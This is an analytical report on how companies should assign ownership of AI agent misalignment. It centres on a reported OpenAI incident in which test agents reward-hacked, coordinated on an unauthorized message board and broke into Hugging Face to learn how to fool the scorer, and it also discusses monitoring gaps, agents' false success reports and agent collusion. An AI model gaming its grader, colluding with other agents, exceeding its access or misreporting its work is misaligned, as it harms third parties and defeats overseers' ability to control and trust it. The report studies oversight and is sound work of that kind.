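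OpenAI published its diagnosis on August 26. According to *OpenAI*, an article on the security news site CyberScoop, the company described a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI had relied on security controls that its models could get around. The alignment problems it blamed were reward hacking, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch.

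Security advisers at IANS focused more on what the people had done. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (IANS, 2026) quotes Jake Williams, who argued that OpenAI's security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the software service but failed to add monitoring to catch them doing it again. Williams called this "nothing short of negligence". His criticism doesn't depend on why the agents behaved as they did, and it fits the restart on July 7 well.

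That recommendation fits June 27 less well. The monitoring worked that day, and responders found the right test and the message board, but they didn't think they needed to stop anything. More monitoring might only have produced more alerts for them to explain away. IANS also recommends that companies define in advance when unexpected agent behavior becomes an incident, which would have been more useful that day.

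OpenAI partly accepts this criticism, acknowledging that weaknesses in escalating early signs of misalignment contributed to the incident. It says in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it says they "should" have.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any of their tasks, although the usual explanation for the attack was that they wanted to steal the answers to the test.

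The agents' remaining problem was the automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. The investigators concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers".

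OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. In its technical report, it presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, although in its summary it also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct answer. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could have made an attack less likely by making the answers harder to find. But agents that already had the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer would still have had a reason to break in.

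A security team could not have learned this from network logs, which would show the same intrusion in either case. The investigators needed the agents' written reasoning and some understanding of how training can lead a model to pursue a high score. This is good evidence that the diagnosis should fall to alignment researchers. But people could see on June 27 that the agents were communicating when they shouldn't have been, even without knowing why.

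### OpenAI's remedy

OpenAI concluded that such behavior does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and decided to add a misalignment protocol to its existing incident response plan. The protocol will list behaviors that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorized coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams must respond and who has "decision rights", the authority to pause a run, isolate a system, notify victims or approve a restart. In August these were still commitments, and OpenAI had not said publicly which roles would hold each power.

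OpenAI uses software to check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misalignment. Before the breach, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI has now extended the monitoring and connected it to a system that notifies security and research staff together. The most severe alerts page them at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

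The table applies these rules to the earlier warnings, on the assumption that OpenAI would have rated each one as severe.

| Date | Decision at the time | What the new rules would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Not disclosed | Escalation, because agents were coordinating without authorization |
| June 27 | Let the run continue | A pause, unless staff could show that the alert was false |
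| July 5 to 7 | Repair the service and resume testing | Approval from whoever has authority over restarts |
| July 19 | Begin stopping runs after about five and a half hours | A pause after 30 minutes |

On July 19, a pause after 30 minutes would have come at about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Responders would first have had to identify which runs to pause, and OpenAI is building tools to make that easier.

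The rule's main strength is that anyone who wants a suspicious run to continue must now give a convincing reason, whereas in June anyone who wanted to stop the run had to give one. An agent therefore doesn't have to keep running while security staff and researchers argue about what is wrong with it. In Abbott's terms, OpenAI has made the two groups share jurisdiction for the first half hour and has put off deciding which of them owns the problem.

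The rule still depends on what counts as a false positive. The port sweep on June 27 happened, so in one sense the alert was true. But a responder who thought port sweeps were a normal part of a hacking test could have called it false and let the run continue. Researchers who received the same alert might have objected if they knew about the message board and were willing to delay the test.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior, so the monitoring may do less well on a failure that nobody has seen before.

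### Warnings that reached the top

On September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no additional safeguards followed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article and calls for OpenAI to replace its management.

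*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarizes the article in Chinese and includes a spokesperson's response that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. According to employees, Brockman and the CISO, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions.

The emails complicate OpenAI's August account, in which information failed to reach the leaders of the response. These employees did reach senior people, who apparently understood the concern but gave the schedule priority. The employees were warning about missing monitoring, though, rather than a message board that someone had already seen. Clearer escalation rules would help when a warning fails to arrive, but much less when executives receive it and decide to go ahead, unless the person with the authority to pause a test can do so against their wishes.

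Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the firings to the incident or to METR. Korbak said the company had told him verbally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three denied wrongdoing and said that current employees were afraid to speak up.

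Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the firings could discourage the kind of report its protocol depends on, because an employee who sees agents exchanging messages has to believe that reporting it is safe.

### How far the case can be trusted

The outside investigation does not cover the decisions described here. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' behavior from July 7 to July 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies from the review. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

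The record of who knew what before July 20 therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which had lawsuits and regulators to consider. It may be accurate, and much of it is unflattering. But OpenAI chose which internal decisions to describe, and it left out the ones most useful here, such as what the May team did and why the on-call staff let the run continue. More may emerge, since fifteen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI for details and Alabama's has issued a subpoena. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 cases of misbehavior by agents from major developers and then called for independent investigations into the causes of the worst such incidents.

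This evidence also comes from a single developer testing an unusually persistent model with safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that, in the same test, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Most companies will never run such a test, and few have an alignment researcher they could page.

The distributor could still copy the 30-minute rule, with much less disruption. OpenAI's pause delayed its most advanced research, while switching off an agent that merges duplicate records would leave the distributor with some duplicates until Monday. But the distributor's agent reported success on a Friday evening, so a rule about alerts would have helped only if something had triggered an alert.

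## Does the owner change which failures are found?

An alert goes off only when something matches a rule written in advance. If the distributor puts its security team in charge of the agent, security analysts will write the rules, choose which records to keep and decide what counts as an incident. Engineers would make each of those choices differently. After a year, the security team might have reported quite different failures from the ones engineers would have reported for the same agent.

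Nobody seems to have compared which failures different owners find in AI agents. But researchers have tested whether managers mainly notice their own department's problems, traced which doctors first recognized child abuse, and counted who uncovers corporate fraud. Their results suggest that the owner matters, though partly for reasons that have little to do with professional training.

### What executives saw in a steel company

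For *Selective Perception* (1958), DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon gave 23 executives from one manufacturing company a long business case about a steel producer and asked each to name the most important problem its new president should deal with. Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17. A gap at least that large would arise by chance 3% to 4% of the time. Four of the five production executives named a problem with the steel producer's organization, compared with four of the other 18.

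Their instructor had reminded them to think like the head of the whole company, but this apparently made little difference. Even some of the exceptions fit the pattern, since three of the five people outside sales who named a sales problem were accountants whose work included analyzing product profitability.

The study was small, and the executives were asked to name only one problem, so a sales executive may have noticed the weak organization and ranked it second. James Walsh's *Selectivity and selective perception* (1988) used managers' entire work histories and three measures of how they processed information, and did not find that they processed it narrowly. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (1995), a field study of top executives by Waller, Huber and Glick, found that the kind of work the executives had done had no effect on which changes they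 perceived outside their organizations.

In *The selective perception of managers revisited*, Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997) repeated both Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the studies' procedures explained their conflicting results. Managers noticed a wider range of problems when the researchers encouraged them to list more. Where experience made a difference, it was mostly associated with failing to notice certain problems, which the researchers called "selective imperception".

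An incident form can have the same effect as those procedures. If the distributor's form has one box for the cause, an analyst will probably write "excessive permissions" and stop there. If it asks for three possible causes, the analyst might also identify the nightly check. On-call staff usually work under procedures that ask for one cause, because they need a diagnosis quickly.

### Who recognized child abuse

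In the mid-twentieth century, parents who had beaten a small child could give a doctor an implausible explanation and expect the doctor to accept it. Crane (2015), in *The bones tell a story*, quotes an American pediatrician who recalled that "doctors were taught to believe what parents told them". At one Colorado hospital, doctors regularly blamed such injuries on brittle bones or unexplained bleeding.

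The first American doctors to question these explanations in print were mostly pediatric radiologists. In 1946 one of them, John Caffey, described six infants with bleeding under the skull and broken bones in their arms and legs. Nobody had reported an accident, but none of the infants had a bone disease, and Caffey concluded that the fractures came from injuries. Another radiologist, Fred Silverman, described three similar infants in 1953 and warned that parents might injure a child and deny it. In 1962 Silverman, the pediatrician Henry Kempe and three other doctors named the problem "the battered child syndrome".

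Radiologists noticed child abuse that doctors closer to the families had missed. In *The "Discovery" of Child Abuse* (1977), the sociologist Stephen Pfohl described four obstacles those doctors faced. Many did not know that abuse was a possible diagnosis, and many could not believe that parents would commit it. They treated the parents as their clients, so an accusation would break a confidence and might lead to a lawsuit. They also disliked getting involved with the courts, which would take the case out of their hands.

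These obstacles were weaker for radiologists because they worked from films and seldom had to face the family. A discovery that could save children's lives would also raise the standing of radiology, which, in Pfohl's account, ranked low among medical specialties partly because radiologists did not treat patients. Calling the discovery a "syndrome" helped keep it within medicine, much as the idea that heavy drinking was a disease had made it a matter for doctors.

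Pfohl's explanation is plausible, but one historical case cannot show which of these differences mattered most. According to Crane, Caffey had practiced as a pediatrician before taking over a radiology department, and Silverman had also trained in pediatrics. Both had learned the same medicine as the doctors who missed the abuse, but they also had another kind of evidence and some distance from the parents, which may have mattered more than their training.

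Once doctors accepted child abuse as a problem, each specialty found its own signs of it. Eye specialists in Britain pointed to damage inside the eye, and skin specialists stressed that they could tell an inflicted bruise from a disorder that makes a child bruise easily. Radiologists argued that the syndrome had features only X-rays could show, and asked for more money for their departments. Crane writes in a later book that definitions differed more clearly between professions than between countries.

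The apparent size of the problem also depended on whose records researchers used. For their 1962 article, Kempe and his co-authors surveyed hospitals and prosecutors about a single year. Seventy-one hospitals reported 302 cases of child abuse, and 77 district attorneys reported 447. The two groups served different places and may not have counted the same children. A researcher who asked only hospitals would have missed any child whose case went straight to the police.

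### Who finds fraud

Companies already pay auditors and other specialists to look for fraud, so past frauds can be used to test how much the official owner of a problem finds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They searched roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credit a regional edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

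In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, journalists and industry regulators outside finance 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, 7 percent. Their 2010 summary stressed that no single group exceeded 20 percent. In an earlier version of the study, everyone with an explicit mandate to find fraud, counted together, found 35 percent of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that followed the Enron scandal, and slightly over half afterward.

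More recent figures cover smaller frauds too. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of the cases, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Customers gave 21 percent of the tips and suppliers 11 percent.

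Official owners therefore find a substantial share of frauds, but people doing other work find many of the rest. An accounts clerk may notice an odd invoice while paying it, without any extra work, whereas an outside investigator has to search for it. The distributor's sales clerk similarly found the agent's deletion while looking up a customer.

Both sets of figures leave out undetected frauds. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its former clients came under extra scrutiny. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used that scrutiny to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. A company's count of detected frauds would therefore depend heavily on how hard people had looked, and so would its count of its AI agents' failures.

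### Where five kinds of failure leave traces

Different failures by misaligned agents can leave evidence in different places. The table shows who would normally read that evidence at a company that has all the staff listed, though many companies have only some of them.

| Failure | Record that holds the trace | Who normally reads it | What would make them act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | Network and access logs | Security analysts | An alert about a forbidden connection or login |
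| False report of success | The agent's report, compared with the actual result | Engineers | A failed test, or a colleague who finds something missing |
| Slow harm to users | Conversations and complaints over weeks or months | Trust and safety or customer service staff | Several similar complaints |
| Skewed decisions | Results of many decisions, sorted by who was affected | Risk and compliance staff | A gap larger than the company's limit, or a regulator's question |
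| Coordination among agents | Messages between agents, and their written reasoning | Alignment researchers | Contact between agents that should be working alone |

Unauthorized access is the failure most likely to be detected, because companies already keep the relevant logs and the rules on access are usually clear. For example, Alibaba's firewall detected unauthorized access by the ROME agent.

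A false report is harder to find because no single record shows it. The distributor's agent reported that the merge was complete, and the database log showed 6,000 deletions. Each looks ordinary on its own, since merging duplicates involves deleting some records. An engineer who thought of this failure could easily write a test to catch it, which would look up every old customer number after a merge and confirm that it still leads to a customer.

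People who commit fraud also leave misleading records. In the ACFE report, 89 percent of cases involved an attempt at concealment, most often by creating a false document. An AI agent can leave an equally wrong record without intending to deceive, for example if it reports success because it has confused two tables.

Harm that builds up slowly may not break a rule in any one conversation. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, a single flattering answer could seem merely polite. Staff who read complaints could recognize the pattern, if users complained. Security staff would see normal use in their logs, and an engineer might even see more frequent use as a success.

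Reviewing decisions one at a time doesn't reveal that they are skewed. Suppose the distributor had a second agent that decided which customers could buy on credit and was told to keep late payments down. The agent might start refusing financially sound new customers, because customers without credit can't pay late. It might approve 80 percent of established customers and 74 percent of equally sound new ones, and give a reasonable explanation for every refusal.

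A risk officer would need about 400 decisions from each group before a six-point gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. At 20 applications a week from each group, that would take nearly five months. The risk officer would also have to think of sorting the decisions by how long each firm had been a customer. The credit department, which holds the data, might see only that late payments had fallen, and so be pleased with the agent.

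Coordination between agents is the hardest failure to assign to an owner, because the evidence can be spread across systems that belong to different teams. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a request to "schedule follow-up emails" that sets off five tools, including a search of 50,000 customer records. When one agent's work triggers another's, no screen shows more than one agent's part of the sequence.

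The same study scored 16 security frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Threats that arise because agents do not behave the same way every time had the lowest average score, 1.23 on a three-point scale, where the researchers had expected at least 2. The scores are only a rough guide, because the study concerns attacks more than misalignment and its threat list was generated by an AI model and then reviewed by an expert. But a security team that followed these frameworks closely would probably still be badly prepared for agents that started working together unprompted.

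Even the right record may not be enough. OpenAI's responders found the agents' message board in June 2026 and still let the test continue.

### A hundred failures and two departments

The choice of owner can distort a company's view of its own agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents fail 100 times in a year. Thirty failures are unauthorized access, 40 are false reports and 30 are slow harm to users. Security analysts find 70 percent of the access failures, 10 percent of the false reports and 5 percent of the slow harm. Engineers find 20, 60 and 20 percent, respectively.

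| Kind of failure | Actual number | Security finds | Engineers find | Both find, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access | 30 | 21 | 6 | 22.8 |
| False reports | 40 | 4 | 24 | 25.6 |
| Slow harm | 30 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Total | 100 | 26.5 | 36 | 55.6 |

The last column assumes that whether one department finds a failure doesn't affect whether the other does. Security misses 30 percent of the access failures and engineers miss 80 percent, so both miss 24 percent (0.3 × 0.8). Together they find the other 76 percent, or 22.8 failures.

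If security alone owns the problem, the incident record contains 26.5 failures, and 21 of them, or 79 percent, are unauthorized access. Unauthorized access actually accounts for 30 percent of failures. A board that reads this record may conclude that it chose the right owner, because most of the recorded failures are security problems. If engineers owned the problem instead, two thirds of the recorded failures would be false reports, and the board could be just as satisfied with its choice.

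The distortion can grow when the company acts on its record. Suppose the security chief moves analysts from checking agents' reports to watching the network, where most incidents seem to occur. The team now finds 80 percent of access failures but only 5 percent of false reports. Although the agents have not changed, the team records 27.5 failures, about as many as before, and 87 percent of them are unauthorized access.

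Engineers find more failures in this example, but that doesn't necessarily make them the better owner. If a typical access failure does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as another failure, security alone uncovers more of the total damage. To make this comparison properly, a company would need to know how much damage its undiscovered failures do, and its incident record doesn't contain that information.

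The joint total of 55.6 is also optimistic, because the two departments probably share some blind spots. Both may rely on a log the agent can edit, or on the agent's own summary of its work. Suppose a fifth of each kind of failure leaves no trace in anything either department reads, but each department still finds the same number as before. All the failures they find then come from the remaining 80, so their findings overlap more, and the joint total falls to 53.9. In the worst case, the department that is weaker at each kind of failure finds only failures that the stronger one also finds, which brings the total down to 51.

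That is still far more than either department finds alone, because they are good at different things. A second team of engineers could be nearly as useful if it worked independently of the first, since the two would then find 55.2 failures between them. But teams with the same training, tests and logs are unlikely to be independent, and if they missed exactly the same failures, the second team would add nothing to the 36 that the first one found. The main advantage of a second profession in this example is that it limits how many failures are missed because of shared blind spots.

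Comparing the two departments' lists can also give the company some idea of how many failures both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Engineers find six access failures here, and on average security has already found 4.2 of them, or 70 percent. If security finds 70 percent of all access failures, its list of 21 implies a total of 30, which matches the actual total.

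This method undercounts failures when neither department can see some of them. If a fifth of access failures leave no trace, security will have found, on average, 5.25 of the engineers' six, and the estimate drops to 24, which omits the six failures that neither department could see. A real company's lists might be so short that one more match would change the result considerably, so the estimate is better treated as a warning than as a measurement.

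### Access and incentives

Professional training may matter less than the example implies. Another view is that people of any profession will find failures if they can see the right records and have a reason to report what they see. In Walsh's study of managers and Waller and colleagues' study of executives, participants' backgrounds did not narrow their perception in the way Dearborn and Simon had suggested, which gives this view some support.

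Fraud is better evidence, because some groups' incentives changed while their profession stayed the same. People who bring forward relevant information under an American law on fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. These rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In October 2002, a new auditing standard also gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud.

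| Group | Comparison | Share of frauds the group exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Other industries, then health care | 14%, then 41% |
| Auditors | Before the new standard, then after | 6%, then 24% |

Dyck and colleagues also found that having inside information raised the probability of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. The effect became statistically indistinguishable from zero when they gave larger frauds more weight, perhaps because outsiders find a large fraud worth the effort of digging for information.

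The results for auditors are less clear than those for employees. The new standard came just after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and a group's share can rise because other groups find less. Still, a fourfold increase would be hard to explain by a change in what auditors knew.

Incentives can also keep people quiet. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than auditors who did not. Of the employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The researchers found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers had any effect. An engineer who recommended an agent and then discovers that it is gaming its checks has a similar but weaker incentive to keep quiet.

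The detection of child abuse followed a similar course. Between 1963 and 1967, every American state passed a law on reporting suspected abuse. These laws gave doctors who treated families a reason to report their suspicions, so detection depended less on specialists who rarely met the parents.

AI auditing also provides some evidence about access. In a blind auditing experiment by Anthropic in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Only the team without access to the model's weights and training data failed to find it.

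The rival view implies that a company could keep its security team as owner and still find more kinds of failure. Suppose the company in the invented example gave its analysts the agents' reports alongside the actual results, and judged the team partly on the false reports it caught. If the share of false reports it caught rose from 10 to 40 percent, the security team would find 38.5 failures in total, slightly more than the engineers' 36. The engineers could also find more if they received the network logs and had time to read them.

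In practice, companies usually assign access and incentives along with the job. A CISO put in charge of agents is likely to use the logs the security team already collects and to report the number of breaches, because the board already judges the CISO on that number. The choice of owner therefore changes what a company finds, even if an analyst and an engineer with the same records and targets would notice the same things.

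Different owners would probably also notice somewhat different things. Many doctors saw injured children without considering abuse. When Kempe's wife Ruth, also a pediatrician, lectured on the subject at American hospitals and universities, about half of the people she met thanked her for confirming what they had suspected. Crane relates that the other half told her they had practiced for years and never seen any evidence of abuse.

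Access and incentives seem to matter more than training to whether anyone looks, but training affects how people interpret what they see. If the distributor's security analyst had the agent's report and the customer count on one screen, they would have the evidence that the report was false, but they would still have to wonder why merging duplicates had removed 6,000 customers.

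## Can the professions share it, or will a new one form?

One analyst may not think to ask why 6,000 customers disappeared, but a colleague might. A company can bring such people together by putting one executive in charge, having a committee or several named owners share decisions, or making each profession responsible for one type of failure. It could also wait for a new occupation to take over the whole job.

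### One executive in charge

In a post for ISACA, the consultant Charles Cresson Wood proposes a chief AI risk officer who would be separate from the chief AI officer. The chief AI officer has to get AI systems built and deployed, and Wood argues that the same person shouldn't also manage their risks. The new officer would report through risk management, compliance or legal. He cites the precedent of security and privacy chiefs who report to the CIO and often see business objectives override their concerns.

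Wood's proposal covers misalignment without using the word. Its examples include AI systems that lie to hide their actions and agents that secretly collude to fix prices. But Wood gives little evidence for the post. Wood claims that about 85 percent of AI projects fail, and calls the combined role a "likely contributor" to these failures without showing any connection.

A separate reporting line could also reduce the officer's influence. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders between December 2025 and February 2026, and only 11 percent named legal, compliance and risk as critical to achieving their objectives. A chief AI risk officer in one of those departments would be free to object, but colleagues could easily ignore the objections. The privacy officers whose colleagues Waldman interviewed were in a similar position.

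In *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, Alspach (2026) reports a similar call from Ryan Whelan, head of cyber intelligence at Accenture. Whelan wants each company to name one responsible executive, possibly the CISO, with the board's full support. Whelan admits this person may feel they are "fighting an uphill battle", because the job is to tell colleagues to slow down. Whelan worries mainly about gaps that adversaries could exploit, so an executive appointed on that basis might overlook a misaligned agent that nobody had attacked.

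All three may be right, but a newly appointed AI risk officer would be a likely customer for each of them. Wood has written a book of more than 175 ready-made AI risk policies, ISACA offers AI certificates, and Accenture helps companies adopt and secure AI.

### Blame without authority

Chief information security officers (CISOs) have reason to be wary of owning AI misalignment risk. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that companies could blame them for incidents they can't prevent. *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* (Erwin, 2026) describes a survey by Fastly, which delivers and protects other companies' websites. The CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach at 73 percent of organizations, but IT operations staff helped manage incidents at 69 percent and cybersecurity teams at 64 percent.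 Forty-three percent of respondents said ownership was clear, and the same share said it wasn't. Erwin is Fastly's CISO, so he has a personal interest in the argument.

CIOs are also taking the blame for AI incidents, according to *The fallout from AI is being felt further across the business* (Hale, 2026). In the WitnessAI survey, executives named the CIO as liable for harm by an agent more than four times as often as the CISO. These results are compatible with Fastly's if people blame the CISO for incidents they call breaches and the CIO for incidents they describe as failures of a tool the CIO bought.

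The usual reply to the scapegoat argument is that responsibility must match authority. Erwin wants boards to ask whether the company gave the CISO the means to deal with a known risk and, if the company delayed, who accepted the risk. Almost all the organizations in Fastly's survey were changing their policies on CISO liability, in some cases by adding legal protection. Erwin points out that this doesn't fix the systems themselves.

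An executive's responsibility for misalignment can only partly match their authority over it, because a company that buys an agent can limit the damage it does but cannot retrain it. It would be fair to hold the executive responsible for that damage, but not for the agent's tendencies. Authority also helps only if the executive uses it, and OpenAI's leaders apparently chose not to use theirs when employees warned them about monitoring.

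### Sharing the work

Deloitte doubts that any one department can manage all the risks of AI. It recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and a risk oversight owner, with one person still accountable for the outcome. It also recommends listing who can approve the system and who can pause it. At the distributor, the sales director might be responsible for the customer records, an engineer might have the power to stop the agent on a Friday night, and the security chief might check that the engineer can actually stop it. Deloitte sells advice on such arrangements and doesn't compare how companies with and without them have fared.

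Like Iyer's scheme for engineering teams, this one specifies who acts but not who works out why an agent misbehaved. A company with 40 agents would have 120 roles to fill, and the same few people would probably fill most of them. They would deal with one agent at a time, so they might miss a failure that several agents shared.

A committee that received every incident report would have a better chance of noticing, and it could hear rival explanations before choosing one. But a committee that meets once a month cannot respond to an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. It is better suited to deciding in advance who may stop an agent and to reviewing incidents afterward. OpenAI's joint protocol, with its 30-minute limit, is much faster than a monthly committee.

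The professions could also adopt Abbott's division of labor, with each handling the type of failure it knows best. But someone has to diagnose a failure before anyone knows its type, and whichever department received the distributor's case first would probably see the type it knows best. Deloitte also argues against leaving each department to manage its own kind of risk, because AI risks cross departmental boundaries.

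### The ethics owners

Technology companies have tried to create a similar occupation before. In the late 2010s, after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's role in election campaigns, many of them hired people to take charge of ethics. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at large companies who had this job or had made it a personal mission. Most had strong backgrounds in computer science. Their task was to turn outside criticism into something the company could act on. For example, one used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to develop guidelines for refusing certain customers.

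Colleagues in law and security could point to established methods and legal requirements, but these "ethics owners" had neither. They also had trouble working out where they belonged, because legal, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design all did related work. In practice, they looked for things the company could do but wasn't yet doing. One interviewee said the lack of regulation made the work easier to organize. Another said the drawback was that people would skip a process they thought was a pointless obstacle "because they don't have to."

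Metcalf and colleagues worried that checklists and software tools would give companies "the illusion of completion". They also noticed that companies learned mostly from one another's public disasters, since few talk about a product they decided not to launch, so a whole industry could develop the same blind spots. The same could happen to people who learn about misalignment mainly from famous database deletions.

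Later studies found similar difficulties. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) found that responsible AI work went undone because people were unsure of their roles. Project managers described the work in terms of product life cycles, and lawyers in terms of governance guidelines.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers. Product teams were friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics workers had little authority or support from leaders. They struggled to get attention when a launch was approaching. Companies rewarded measurable results, which the ethics workers couldn't easily show, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships they relied on. Because they had to work by persuasion, raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.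 The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or other concerns, so the interviews may not be representative.

Some of these jobs did not last. Twitter laid off nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft cut one of its ethics teams a few months later, although it kept its Office of Responsible AI.

Other occupations have picked up related work. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026) analyzed 1,143 American job postings for privacy work from the summer of 2025. More than half mentioned AI, and employers often added AI governance to an existing privacy role. The sample included only jobs with privacy-related titles, so it cannot show how many separate AI governance jobs existed. Similarly, most of the heads of AI security in the survey Hinton describes also hold another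 leadership role.

Misalignment specialists would have some advantages over ethics owners. Harm such as a deleted database is easier to count than unfairness in a product, and some laws now require the largest AI developers to manage related risks. But specialists who wanted to delay a launch would face the same pressure, as the testers of OpenAI's GPT-4o update did.

### What AI safety lacks

AI safety researchers know more about misalignment than any of the four occupations does as a whole, and many already work as machine learning engineers. They could form their own profession, but they have only part of what a profession needs.

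| Requirement | What AI safety has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Body of knowledge | Evaluations, replays of incidents, and methods for studying a model's internal workings | Agreement on what a good test result proves |
| Training | Research degrees and fellowships | A standard curriculum |
| Entry rules | Each employer's hiring standards | A license or widely recognized qualification |
| Clients | AI developers and some governments | Ordinary companies willing to pay for a diagnosis |

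The lack of clients may be the most serious gap for companies that buy AI. The distributor might pay someone to restore its records, but it probably wouldn't pay a researcher to run experiments for two weeks to find out why the agent deleted them. As long as most of the work is at AI developers, the field can remain a research specialty within a few companies.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, contrasts AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have centuries of experience in defining good practice, and can lose their license. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their duties are mainly to their company and its shareholders. An association can expel a software engineer for misconduct, but the engineer can usually keep working. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems first.

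Mittelstadt wrote about AI developers in general, but much of this applies to safety researchers. When OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, no professional body had the standing to decide whether they had shared information improperly or acted as responsible researchers should. A doctor in a similar dispute could at least cite a professional code that the hospital did not write.

### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

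The United Kingdom is trying to create a profession for AI assurance, the broader work of checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and giving others evidence of it. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that the sector employs 12,500 people. The government considered certifying practitioners, certifying their processes and accrediting their firms, and decided that starting with practitioners had the most potential in the near term.

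The UK government warns in its roadmap that setting up a regulated body immediately "may be premature", because nobody has yet established which combination of machine learning, law and other skills the work requires. Certificates already exist, but their quality is hard to judge, and none came from an organization accredited by the UK's national accreditation service. The government therefore wants a code of ethics and a skills framework first, with certification or registration later. It suggests starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

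In June 2026 a minister announced a consortium to do this, led by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the other founding members, which include the national accreditation service, the national standards body, the Chartered Quality Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. No AI developer is among them. In its first year, the consortium is to produce the skills framework, a voluntary code and a registration process. It will also set out the information assessors need from the companies they assess.

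The plan could give the new occupation the single recognizable association that Abbott thought a profession needs. But the association's founding members know more about standards and quality than about why models misbehave, and the skills framework will draw on cybersecurity, data science and internal audit. The profession might therefore be good at checking whether the distributor keeps logs and tests its agent, but poor at explaining why the agent deleted customer records.

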